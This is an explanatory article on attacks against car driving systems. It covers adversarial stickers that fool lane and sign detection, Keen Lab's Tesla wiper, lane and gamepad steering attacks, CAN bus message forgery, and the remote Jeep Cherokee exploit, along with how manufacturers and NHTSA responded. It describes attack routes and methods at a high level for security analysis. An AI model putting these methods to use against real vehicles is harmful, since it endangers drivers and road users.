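# Laboratory attacks on driving systems and the risk they pose on real roads

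## Driving systems, threat models and what makes an attack practical

An attack on a driving system is a deliberate attempt to make the software that steers, brakes or accelerates a car do something its maker and driver did not intend. Researchers stage such attacks in simulators, on test tracks and sometimes on ordinary production cars. Well-known results cited by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), include cars that swerved into the oncoming lane and stop signs that software misread as speed limit signs. Researchers and manufacturers tend to disagree about whether such results should worry anyone on a public road. Manufacturers often accept that an experiment worked but say its conditions were unrealistic. To judge that reply, readers need some idea of how a car turns sensor readings into movement and what an attacker would need.

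### From the sensors to the brakes

Most driving software works as a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that fires infrared laser pulses and builds a cloud of three-dimensional points from the reflections) supply raw measurements. The perception stage turns these into a list of things on the road. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes each entry for a camera image as a box around part of the picture, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review article.) Localization works out where the car is, prediction estimates where other road users are heading, and planning picks a path and a speed. Control then converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking commands. Some systems replace these stages with a single "end-to-end" model that maps sensor data straight to control commands.

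Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so an error in perception can lead to a sudden stop or a collision. The error may also have no effect on how the vehicle drives, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in an earlier *SoK*, give two reasons. The missed object may still be too far away to matter for emergency braking, and a tracker, which follows objects from one camera frame to the next, may tolerate the miss. Attacks are therefore measured in two ways. Model-level success is the share of frames or inputs on which the model gives the wrong output. System-level success means that the whole vehicle function goes wrong when it matters, which may never happen even when model-level success is high.

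The commands travel over another set of computers. According to *CAN Disabler* (2026), a modern car has more than 70 control units, which are small computers that run functions such as steering, braking or infotainment. The most common network between them is the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), which Bosch released in 1986. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in a *SoK* on its security. The bus is a pair of wires with no central controller. A unit waits until the wires are idle, then broadcasts a short message that begins with an identifier. If two units start together, the message with the lower identifier goes first.

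Normally only one unit sends messages under a given identifier, but the basic protocol does not authenticate senders. According to *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025), any unit can therefore transmit under another's identifier. A receiving unit cannot tell from the identifier whether a message is forged. On an undivided network, a compromised infotainment unit could give an attacker a route to the brakes.

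That design dates from a time when cars had no outside connections. Newer networks can provide some of the missing protection. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes dividing a car into secure zones so that no channel leads from infotainment to the brakes. Serag and colleagues are less hopeful that new wiring alone would solve the problem, because they trace most of CAN's weaknesses to causes that other shared in-vehicle networks have too. However, they consider CAN easier to secure than its reputation suggests.

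### Who is driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The most important distinction for security is between driver assistance and driverless vehicles. Driver assistance, levels 1 and 2, steers or brakes while a human must watch the road and stay responsible. A driverless vehicle doesn't need anyone inside to be ready to take over, though at level 4 it can drive itself only within a limited area or set of conditions. Level 3 falls between the two, since the driver may look away but must take over when alerted.

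A product's name is a poor guide to whether the car needs a driver's supervision. Tesla sells a system named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but its fine print requires the driver to watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Tesla aims to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and then only to cars that join its robotaxi fleet, inside set zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, already runs without drivers, and its service operates in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). If an attack causes an error that a watchful driver would correct in a second, the driver can correct it in a supervised Tesla, but in a Waymo the software has to.

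### Two families of attack

An attacker can break into the car's internal network or the software of a control unit, then send forged messages or change what the software does. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the computers intact and give the sensors false input, which the software then processes as designed. Examples include stickers on a sign, a 3D-printed object in the lane, laser pulses that add points to a lidar's picture, and fake satellite signals.

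The two families of attack are mostly studied separately. Serag and colleagues leave out attacks on external sensors by devices that never connect to the bus, and NIST leaves break-ins to traditional cybersecurity. The split makes sense because the two families are difficult for different reasons. In the first, the hard part is usually breaking in, and an attacker who has done so may be able to command the brakes directly. In the second, the hard part is getting something as easy to place as a sticker on a sign to change how the car drives.

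A manufacturer can fix a particular software flaw with an update, but false scenes exploit how a trained model generalizes. NIST notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken the defences published in this field.

Some experiments combine a break-in with a false scene, using malware inside the car to alter camera images before the model receives them. The attacker must gain access to the car's systems and still cannot be sure the altered images will have the intended effect. This makes most sense for an attacker who wants the crash to look like an ordinary perception error.

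The tool that made false scenes a research field is the adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. NIST's account of the basic method is an optimization problem. Given a model f, an image x and a wrong label t that the attacker would like to see, the attacker looks for a small change δ that solves:

minimize L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures how far the model's output is from the wrong label, and ε caps the size of the change so that a person still sees the original object. An attacker who has the model can calculate which way to nudge each pixel, make the change, and repeat. In the standard road example, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs that a human driver would still read correctly.

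### What a threat model states

The claim that "the car can be hacked" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) emphasizes the information and actions available to the attacker.

In the sticker attack, the goal might be to make a car run a stop sign. The knowledge is whatever the attacker has learned about the car's sign detector, the access is a public pavement, and the capability is a printer and a few undisturbed minutes. In a break-in, the goal might be to disable one particular person's brakes. The attacker must know which messages the brake unit acts on and needs access through either a remote flaw or a short time with the car, perhaps during a service. The capability is the skill and equipment to send those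 messages.

Experiments often assume that the attacker knows a lot about the target model. A white-box attacker designs the input with full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. An attacker who lacks this knowledge can try a transfer attack, which means designing the input on a model they have access to and using it on the target in the hope that both make the same mistake. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 66.7% were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box, although settings that gave the attacker less knowledge were becoming more common by 2022. In the newer review by Khan and colleagues, black-box attacks are still largely confined to cameras, while the work on lidar and radar relies on white-box assumptions.

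White-box results are still useful. NIST argues that such tests measure a system against the worst adversary it could meet, which is what an engineer wants to know. They are weak evidence of what a stranger with a printer could do. However, a stranger can buy or rent the same model of car and test attacks on it, so keeping a commercial system secret protects it less than it seems to.

### Practicality as a chain of conditions

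Suppose the question is whether an attack will actually hurt someone. Five things have to happen:

- T: an attacker wants the result enough to try.
- A: the attacker gets the access that the attack needs.
- F: the false input survives real conditions. For a sticker this means distance, angle, light and weather; for a forged message, it means that the receiving unit acts on it.
- M: the false input leads to a wrong manoeuvre, one that would injure somebody if it ran its course.
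- N: neither the driver nor the software recovers in time.

The chance of harm H is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(H) = P(T) × P(A | T) × P(F | T, A) × P(M | T, A, F) × P(N | T, A, F, M)

The bar means "given that", so the last factor is how often drivers fail to catch this particular error, at this speed and after this much warning, rather than how often they catch errors in general. A slow drift towards the kerb and a sharp swerve into oncoming traffic could have very different values of N.

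All the numbers in this example are invented. It covers one junction over one year, and one car with driver assistance that passes the stop sign once, after any tampering. The chance that somebody tries to tamper with the sign is 0.01, and the chance that they can reach it is 0.9, because access is easy. The stickers work on this car in this light with probability 0.3. If they work, the probability that the car fails to stop when there is cross traffic to hit is 0.2, and the probability that the driver and the emergency braking both miss the failure is 0.05.

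0.01 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000027

That is about 1 in 37,000. If a laboratory improved the stickers until they never failed, F would rise from 0.3 to 1 and the result would rise to 0.00009, which is still small. If instead the driver has stopped paying attention and N is really 0.5, the original figure rises tenfold with no extra work by the attacker.

Experiments usually measure one or two of these factors and assume the rest. Shen and colleagues found that 74.6% of the works they surveyed tested only the AI component, which gives evidence about F but not M. That count is from 2022, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues found the same shortage of system-level evidence in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They looked for attacks on learned models with a reported failure of the vehicle itself, and kept 21 of the 50 papers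 on their final reading list. The rejected papers included some that had tested only on recorded data, or with cameras on cars that a human was driving. Most of the 48 studies in the 2026 review by Khan and colleagues still used datasets or simulation for their evaluation.

An experiment on moving hardware can leave just as many questions unanswered. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran five classes of attack on small research vehicles at 1 to 2 metres per second and measured how far the steering deviated. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the system's own actions changed what it sensed next. For most of the attacks, the threat model assumes that the attacker already has full knowledge of the driving model and access to the vehicle's network. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about M for a single-camera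 vehicle with no special defences. It sets A to 1 by assumption, as the paper openly states, and gives no value for N because there was no driver.

Researchers can reasonably measure one factor while holding the earlier ones fixed, because that is how to estimate a conditional probability and nobody can responsibly test the whole chain on unsuspecting motorists. Reading that one factor as P(H) is a mistake, and manufacturers can make the opposite one. Part of Tesla's defence against the 2019 demonstrations on its Autopilot was that the driver would take over. That is a claim that N is small, and it needs measurements as much as the researchers' claims do.

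Even a factor that really is small may not settle the matter, because an attacker does not always have to pay for the whole chain again with each new victim. The stickers stay up. Once they are on the sign, the chance of harm per passing car in the invented example is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.003. Let 1,000 such cars go by. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one ends in harm is:

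1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.95

Multiplying by 0.009, the probability that an attacker tries and gets access, gives about 0.0086 for the junction over the year, more than 300 times the single-car figure.

The cars' outcomes are probably not independent. Cars of one make run much the same software, so the stickers may fool nearly all of them or none. If the 0.3 reflects uncertainty about whether the stickers work on that software at all, the chance of harm cannot exceed 0.3 even with a thousand cars. The figure for the junction is then about 0.0027, still a hundred times the single-car figure. Early detection would lower it, since somebody may notice the sign or the first near miss long before the thousandth car. If any factor is zero, the risk stays zero however many cars pass.

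How much repetition matters therefore depends on which factors the attacker must supply again each time. An attacker who has to install a device by hand needs access to every car, but one who exploits a remote flaw in software that a whole fleet shares might need to find it only once. Fleets are also growing. Waymo, for example, has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

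## Three attacks on Tesla Autopilot in 2019 and the company's replies

In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published three attacks on a Tesla Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the team started the wipers with a picture on a television, led the car into the oncoming lane with stickers on the road, and steered it with a wireless gamepad. The car's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that could keep it in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead.

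Tesla replied to each attack separately, and Tencent Keen Security Lab published the replies on its website. Tesla disputed how likely the attacks were, how much harm they could do, or whether anyone could still carry them out, but it did not deny that any of them had worked. Each objection needs a different kind of evidence.

### Wipers on a dry windshield

Most automatic wipers rely on an optical sensor that detects drops on the glass. Tesla used a wide-angle camera and a neural network instead. The network scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely the windshield was to be wet, and a high enough score started the wipers.

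Keen began with altered image files. The team had already broken into the Autopilot computer of its own test car, so it could feed the network any image and read the score. It treated the network as a black box. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need huge numbers of trials, so the team used particle swarm optimization, a search in which 50 random noise patterns moved step by step towards the best patterns found so far. This raised the score of one dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, with changes that people could hardly see, and the wipers started working very fast.

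An attacker on the road cannot edit the camera's pixels, so the team displayed images on a television screen instead. Fine speckled noise barely raised the score, probably because the camera could not resolve it. A coarser pattern, similar to the texture of water or stone, had the same effect as sprinkling water on the glass. The television test shows that the wiper trick worked without feeding images directly into the system, although Naked Security's *Researchers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into driving into oncoming traffic* said this was required. An attacker would need control of one such car to find the picture, but would then need only a screen near the victim's car.

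Tesla replied that the television had stood directly in front of the windshield, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and that there was no safety or security issue. It added that the automatic setting for the wipers was still in beta and that drivers could control them manually.

Tesla's point about the television concerns how likely the attack is, and the test as Keen ran it supports Tesla. Keen suggested that a screen beside the road or in the back window of a taxi might also work, but it reported no test of either. It also noted that the wide-angle lens greatly shrinks the screen's share of the image. A taxi's screen would be further away and moving, so the pattern might well fail. Driving behind a taxi with the pattern on its rear screen would show whether it does.

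Tesla's reply about the consequences of the wiper attack is hard to fault. Wipers on dry glass are a nuisance, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would lead to a crash, so using a better screen for the attack would add little risk. The beta label is irrelevant because it shows customers only that a feature is unfinished, not how easily someone can fool it.

Keen chose the wipers partly because their simple function made them a good place to start. It then used similar methods to attack lane detection, which directly affects where the car goes.

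### Stickers at an intersection

The team first tried a hiding attack to keep the car from detecting a real lane line. Only heavy noise on the camera image erased the line. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but Keen judged that even the smallest patches that worked were too conspicuous for a driver to miss. It concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust, perhaps because the company had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

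That robustness suggested an appearing attack, because a network that recognizes a lane from a few worn fragments might also detect one where none exists. Drawing three tiny squares into a camera image produced a confident lane detection. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, followed the stickers as a continuation of the car's lane marking. Partway across, it mistook the line on the car's left for the right-hand line of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

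This goes further than most sticker experiments. The false input worked on a real road surface, which is evidence about condition F in the chain, and a whole production car made the wrong manoeuvre, which is evidence about condition M. However, the paper does not report the speed or the number of attempts.

A later study fills some of the gaps. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, used the same car model and software version, and turned the design of the stickers into an optimization problem. They gave each candidate marking x a score:

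S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_marking(x)

V_lane is the total brightness of the false lane in the network's output, where a brighter pixel means more confidence. V_marking is the total brightness that the marking adds to the camera image. A high score means a faint mark produces a strong false lane. In tests on five camera images, the best scores ranged from about 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean ground. On a real road, a single white strip one centimetre wide produced a false lane in both bright and dark conditions.

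Jing and colleagues then let the car cross an intersection on Autosteer at an average of more than 40 km/h. With no human input, it moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. They describe one crossing and give no success rate. They also say the stickers are hard for a driver to notice, but they based their score on pixels and did not test this on drivers. They acknowledge that a driver who knew about the attack and watched the ground closely might see the stickers.

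Tesla replied to the original demonstration by saying that the researchers had altered the road around the car. The company said this was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be prepared to do so. Tesla thus accepted that the attack worked. It did not address how easily an attacker could get access to the road, though anyone can walk up to a public intersection.

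Every attack of this kind requires somebody to alter the road, so that requirement does not make this one unlikely. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, put the objection better in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. He called the stickers "more akin to a booby trap" than a bug, and thought it very hard to define the limits of such tampering. Carmakers indeed cannot design for every possible trap.

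Keen's complaint was narrower. It found that the car had chosen its path from the detected lane lines alone, even though the false lane led into the oncoming lane. Software that checked where a lane led could have rejected the false lane. The same check might also help with markings that are misleading by accident. One reader commented under the Naked Security article that the lane tracker in a Ford Focus regularly followed blacked-out lines from roadworks. This is only an anecdote, but roads with such lines are common.

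A human driver could pass over the stickers without trouble, but a Tesla on Autopilot might not, which is another difference from an ordinary booby trap. The Register's *FYI* (2019) pointed out that crash investigators would have found such small stickers very hard to spot.

Tesla's reply was mostly that drivers can override the car and should be ready to do so, but the risk depends on what drivers actually do. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has written that systems at this level should be designed to help the driver monitor them and take over if necessary. On that view, the carmaker shares responsibility for whether the driver is ready.

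Testing the claim would require timing how quickly unsuspecting drivers react to this particular swerve, on a track or in a simulator. Neither Tesla nor Keen offered such a measurement. Jing and colleagues wrote that at about 40 km/h the car needs 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, while drivers take between 1.20 and 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. They concluded that the driver does not have enough time.

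The 0.918 seconds looks like a calculation and not a timing. At 40 km/h a car covers 10.2 metres in that time, which is exactly the length of a straight path that leaves the road's direction at 30 degrees and ends 5.1 metres to the side. A real car has to turn first. To move that far sideways from a straight course in 0.918 seconds, it would need a sideways acceleration of at least:

2 × 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12.1 m/s²

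That is more than 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary road tyres do not usually grip that well. At a brisk but more plausible 3 m/s², the same movement takes about 1.8 seconds, longer than the quoted reaction times. So the comparison does not show that a driver has no time to react. Tesla may still have been wrong, because the car is partly in the wrong lane well before it has moved 5.1 metres, and a driver who has been letting the car steer may react more slowly than the quoted figures.

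In any case, the override argument would be no defence for the unsupervised cars that Tesla now plans.

It is unclear whether Tesla ever changed the software in response. The Register asked the company but had no answer to that question when it published its article. When Jing and colleagues reported their follow-up, Tesla confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but it did not mention any plan for a fix.

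### The gamepad and the way into the car

The steering attack required Keen to hack into the car first, and the team had been hacking Teslas since 2016. *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017) describes its first remote attack. The team got in through the car's web browser, went through the computer behind the central display and the gateway that connects the car's networks, and then sent forged messages on the CAN bus. According to Fortune (2016), the team's video shows them remotely applying the brakes of a moving Model S.

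Tesla sent out an update within ten days and called the risk to customers "very low", because the driver had to be using the browser and the car had to be close enough to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot to connect to it. That reply is useful because outsiders can check the conditions it names. Nie and colleagues describe somewhat wider conditions. Many cars had stored the details of Tesla's guest Wi-Fi so they could join it automatically, and an attacker could exploit this by imitating that network. The team also believed that a deceptive web page could deliver the attack over the mobile network, with no hotspot nearby, although the paper does not report a test of that route.

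Tesla's update also introduced code signing, which checks that new software comes from the manufacturer. Keen got in again in 2017. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Over-the-Air* that the work had become much more difficult. Tesla had fixed almost all the well-known flaws in the core of the operating system, so the team had to find a new one. This time it reached the Autopilot computer, in a Model X with software version 17.17.4. Tesla fixed these flaws too.

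The 2019 demonstration showed what an attacker could do from there. Autopilot normally sends steering angles to the power steering as CAN messages, and counters, timestamps and a second network made it hard to slip in forged ones. Keen got round this by changing the program that writes the genuine messages, so that it sent angles from the gamepad. A phone relayed the commands over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. How much control this gave depended on what the car was doing:

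| State of the car | Control over the steering |
|---|---|
| Parked | No limits |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Possible at about 8 km/h, apparently because the computer treated the car as parking itself |
| Adaptive cruise control on, at high speed | No limits |
| Adaptive cruise control off | Possible "by one chance" |

On its website, Tencent Keen Security Lab claimed that the gamepad worked "even when the Autopilot system is not activated by the driver". The results for a parked car and for one moving at 8 km/h support that claim. The evidence is much weaker for a car at road speed with cruise control off. The paper's phrase "by one chance" might mean that the attack worked once or that it worked occasionally. The paper gives no speed for this case.

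Even so, the result weakens the argument that drivers can override an attack. Drivers who turn on Autosteer have been told to watch it, but those who have turned nothing on have no reason to expect the wheel to move by itself, and they cannot stop the attack by switching Autopilot off. Their one advantage is that their hands are probably already on the wheel. Keen reported no test of whether a driver could hold the wheel against the commands. Its demonstration was also done from inside the car, with the person holding the gamepad in the front seat, according to The Register.

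Tesla's reply to this attack relied on earlier updates rather than on the driver. The company said it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" with an update in 2017 and released another comprehensive security update in 2018, both before Keen reported this research. It added that "we have never seen a single customer ever affected" by anything in the report.

Tesla's statement about updates concerns access. If Tesla had closed the only way in, then A was zero for this route and the effect on the steering no longer mattered. Keen's paper partly confirms Tesla's statement. In an appendix, Keen states that the flaw it used to take over the Autopilot computer worked in version 2018.6.1 and that Tesla had fixed it in version 2018.24. The 2017 update therefore cannot have been enough, since Keen took over a car with 2018 software. The later update did remove this flaw. The remaining risk from it would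 depend on how many cars were still running older versions, and Tesla did not give that number.

Keen wrote that it could take over the Autopilot computer remotely, but the flaw it documents for version 2018.6.1 gives access to that computer only from the car's internal network. To explain how an attacker would reach that network from outside, the paper refers back to the 2017 attack on older software, and Nie and colleagues mention that Tesla upgraded the browser's engine in early 2018. The paper therefore leaves some doubt about whether a stranger could have remotely taken over the version that Keen steered.

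Even after an update removes one flaw, an attacker who found another way to control the Autopilot computer would again control the steering, unless Tesla has changed how the power steering checks its instructions. Keen found ways into software from 2016, 2017 and 2018. Tesla's fixes evidently made the work harder, but they did not stop Keen.

Tesla could report only the cases among customers that it was able to detect, and it did not explain how it would have recognized one. Its statement also covers only the past, so it provides little evidence of what might happen once an attack becomes public, although Tesla had by then released a fix for this one.

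### Praise, a refused bounty and a shareholder

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded publicly on 1 April 2019: "Solid work by Keen, as usual". In a statement quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla said the report was not eligible for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". The bounty was up to $15,000 at the time, according to FreightWaves. Keen had been in Tesla's hall of fame for security researchers in 2016 and 2017.

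Tesla's current rules suggest a reason for the refusal, though the rules may have been different in 2019. Tesla's *Product Security* limits research to the security mechanisms of its infotainment system, gateway, control units and energy products. Stickers on a road do not defeat any of those mechanisms. The gamepad attack did involve a control unit, but Tesla said it had already fixed the main flaw. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the attacks were, and so is Musk's praise.

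Tencent was also one of Tesla's largest shareholders, having paid $1.78 billion for 5% of the company, according to Fortune's *The Chinese Maker of WeChat Is Now One of Tesla’s Biggest Shareholders* (2017). Electrek (2017) described the stake as passive and quoted Musk welcoming Tencent as "an investor and advisor". In April 2019, Deng's *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws* still referred to Tencent as a shareholder. Keen's paper should have mentioned the investment but does not.

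It is hard to say which way the stake would have biased the researchers. A part-owner has little to gain from making Tesla's cars look more dangerous than they are, and might prefer gentle wording. But Keen had attacked a Tesla before Tencent bought the shares, and it published the lane attack even though Tesla dismissed it. Ideally, a team with no connection to either company would repeat the experiment. The 2021 follow-up was not independent, since five of its eight authors were affiliated with Keen.

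## Remote control of a car: what access the attacker needs

Keen could steer a Tesla with a gamepad only because it had already broken into the car's computers. This access is condition A in the chain. People who call such attacks unrealistic often mean that a criminal could not get the access the researchers had. This objection was a good one when critics first raised it in 2010, but it has since become weaker, more so for some cars and kinds of attack than for others.

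"Access" can mean the ability to work out an attack beforehand or the ability to deliver it to the victim's car, a distinction Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues made in 2011 in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. The attacker can work out the attack on another car of the same model, so they may never need to touch the victim's.

The routes into a car can be ranked by what an attacker needs to deliver the attack. At the lowest level, the attacker plugs a device into a cable inside the car, usually at the diagnostic port that workshops use, and reaches one car at a time. Short-range radio, such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or the signals from tyre sensors, requires a transmitter within about 5 to 300 metres, depending on the channel. The mobile network can remove the distance limit and put every car with the same flaw within reach. At the highest level are the manufacturer's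 own servers, which can already send commands to all the cars that use its online services.

An attacker with any of these levels of access may still be unable to steer or brake the car. A gateway between the car's networks can block messages that should not pass from one to another. Message authentication lets a control unit use a secret key to check who sent a command. Some units also ignore certain commands unless the car is parked or moving slowly. The barriers an attacker meets depend more on the car's design than on the level of access.

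### From the diagnostic port to a phone call

In 2010 Karl Koscher, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, connected a computer to the internal network of a complete car. By sending messages over the network, they could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did, stop the engine, and falsify the speedometer reading. Critics replied that an attacker would have to get into the car to send these messages, and could then simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues later called this criticism justifiable.

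Cutting a car's brake line leaves obvious evidence and gives the attacker little control over the timing, whereas malicious software can be set to act on a certain date or at a certain place. But for someone who wants to injure one particular person and can already reach that person's car, hacking adds a lot of work for a modest advantage.

The team responded in 2011 by looking for ways to break into a car without the attacker touching it. It bought a moderately priced sedan whose manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of them that year, and rated each route by how many cars it could reach and how much effort it took to develop. Every route the team built gave it full control of the car's internal networks.

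| Route into the car | Cars it could reach | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Device plugged into the diagnostic port (2010) | Small | Low |
| False update on a CD | Small | Medium |
| Altered song on a CD | Medium | Medium to high |
| One workshop's diagnostic device | Small | Low |
| Malware that spreads between workshop devices | Viral | Low |
| Bluetooth, directly from the attacker | Small | Low to medium |
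| Bluetooth, through the owner's own phone | Large | Low to medium |
| Mobile network | Large | Medium to high |

Bluetooth attacks depended on pairing as well as distance. To attack directly, the team had to pair a laptop with the car by guessing its PIN, which took 13.5, 12.5 and 0.25 hours in three trials. The driver would have noticed nothing, but an attacker might have had to stay near the running car for more than 12 hours. A malicious app on the owner's phone could exploit the same flaw without the attacker guessing the PIN or staying nearby, because the phone was already paired. The team built and tested such an app but did not try to get it into an app store.

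An attack through a repair workshop further weakens the objection that an attacker needs physical access to the car. Mechanics plug the same diagnostic device into one car after another. The team found that anyone who got onto a workshop's network could infect this device, which would then infect each car and look for other devices of the same kind. The attacker could be anywhere, because a technician would connect the device to the car.

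To reach the car over the mobile network, the researchers called its built-in phone and played a sound that carried the attack. The driver did not have to do anything.

An attacker could reach the brakes by any of these routes because the car had no effective internal barrier. It had several CAN buses, but a few control units connected to more than one, and the researchers could turn those units into bridges. They had first assumed that carmakers separated the buses for security, but industry experts told them the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration.

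The study covered one car model, which the researchers did not name. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the work, and any carmaker could assume its own cars were different.

### The 2013 demonstration and the Jeep

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, wanted to make such work repeatable. With a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, they took control of functions in a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, and published their tools and the exact messages they used. They also showed that forged messages could turn the steering wheel, because newer cars had parking and lane-keeping functions that steer by computer. They connected to both cars by cable. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), they explain that they took remote entry for granted because the 2011 study had already demonstrated it.

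Carmakers dismissed the 2013 demonstration because it required a cable plugged into the car. Toyota said its focus was "to prevent hacking from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle" and called its systems "robust and secure". This was not unreasonable for the Prius, since nobody had shown a remote way into one, but it was a weak general defence. The 2011 study had shown on another car that a remote attacker could reach the point where the cable connected, and anyone who managed this on a Prius would find the rest of the attack already published.

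Miller and Valasek then looked for a car in which they could demonstrate the whole attack. They compared the designs of many models and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, because it had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and several computer-controlled driving functions. They also mention that it fitted their budget. Because they picked the car as a promising target, their result cannot show how common such weaknesses were.

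The attacker needed a device on Sprint's mobile network, which the Jeep also used. An ordinary internet connection was not enough, but the device could be anywhere in the United States. Valasek reached the Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh. The car's radio, which was also its infotainment computer, accepted commands from strangers through a port that the manufacturer had left open by mistake. The driver did not have to click or approve anything.

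The radio processor that the researchers had taken over could not send CAN messages itself, because a separate chip did that. They replaced that chip's software and could then send messages to every control unit, including the one for the brakes, with no gateway in between. Their forged messages carried counters and checksums, which catch accidental errors but do not prove who sent a message. An attacker who has worked out the formula can calculate both.

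The control units were a bigger obstacle. Most of them ignored diagnostic messages, which are commands meant for mechanics, once the car was going faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour (8 to 16 km/h). The researchers needed these messages to disable the brakes and to fully control the steering. The Jeep's parking assistant switched off when genuine and forged messages conflicted, so they first had to silence the genuine sender with diagnostic messages, which worked only at low speed. The Prius had been easier to control because its brakes responded to whichever message arrived more often.

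The researchers showed that the Jeep attack could turn the wheel in a car park, but they did not show that it could do so on a motorway. They said they had put little effort into this part of the work, and that an attacker who could forge the speed reading might get round the limit.

Other functions had no such protection. In July 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep for *Wired* while the two men attacked it from ten miles away. They disabled the transmission and the car slowed to a halt, according to ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015). Fortune (2015) reports that the Jeep was cruising on a highway at the time. Losing power in fast traffic is dangerous even if the steering and brakes still work.

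To estimate how many vehicles were exposed, the researchers scanned the network and counted those that responded. They saw 2,695 vehicles, and 21 of the sightings were repeats. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, since few repeats imply a large population. The formula gave:

N ≈ (2,695 − 1)² / (21 − 2) ≈ 382,000

With the margin of error, the estimate ranged from 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles. It was rough, because the method assumes two separate samples and the researchers describe a single scanning session. The recall covered about three times as many vehicles as the top of that range. The scan also showed that one vulnerable car could find others, so malware could in principle have spread from car to car across the country. The researchers did not build such malware or break into any of the vehicles they found.

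### Why the regulator wanted a recall

An outside security test found the open port in January 2014, according to a chronology that FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, wrote for the regulator. The company closed the port in new 2015 models from July 2014, but it did not release an update for 2013 and 2014 models until July 2015. Miller and Valasek had reported the open service to the company in October 2014, and in May 2015 they added that it was accessible over the mobile network.

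On 15 July 2015, FCA US told NHTSA that it planned to send a service bulletin and letters to customers. On 21 July, the day *Wired* published its article, NHTSA asked for a safety recall instead. The company agreed on 23 July and recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It said that it knew of no accident, injury or break-in outside research, and that it had not determined that the flaw was a safety defect under US law.

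NHTSA disagreed with the company's statement about the defect. In a 2015 letter to the company, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities*, it wrote that an attacker could remotely control certain vehicle systems, "increasing the risk of a crash", and that the company had to carry out the recall regardless of its statement.

The letter does not estimate how likely an attack was. NHTSA had evidence that an attacker could get into a car's systems and make it behave dangerously, but none that any criminal had tried. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened the investigation into the flaw, lists no complaints and gives the public demonstration as the reason for concern. The *ODI Resume* (2016) that closed the case lists 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking. Owners sent 26 of them after the magazine article appeared, and the agency confirmed none.

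It made sense to act before anyone was attacked, because anyone with the right software and a Sprint connection could exploit this flaw, and the first malicious use could have affected many cars on the same day. When an attacker has to go to each car in person, early cases can serve as a warning.

FCA US also revived the old objection in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), a later version of its recall filing, which states that using the flaw "required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a subject vehicle" and a long time to write the code. Those requirements did apply to the research. Miller and Valasek needed a Jeep of their own to develop the attack, but they could then use it on other people's Jeeps without touching them. The filing treats the preparation as if an attacker had to repeat it for each victim.

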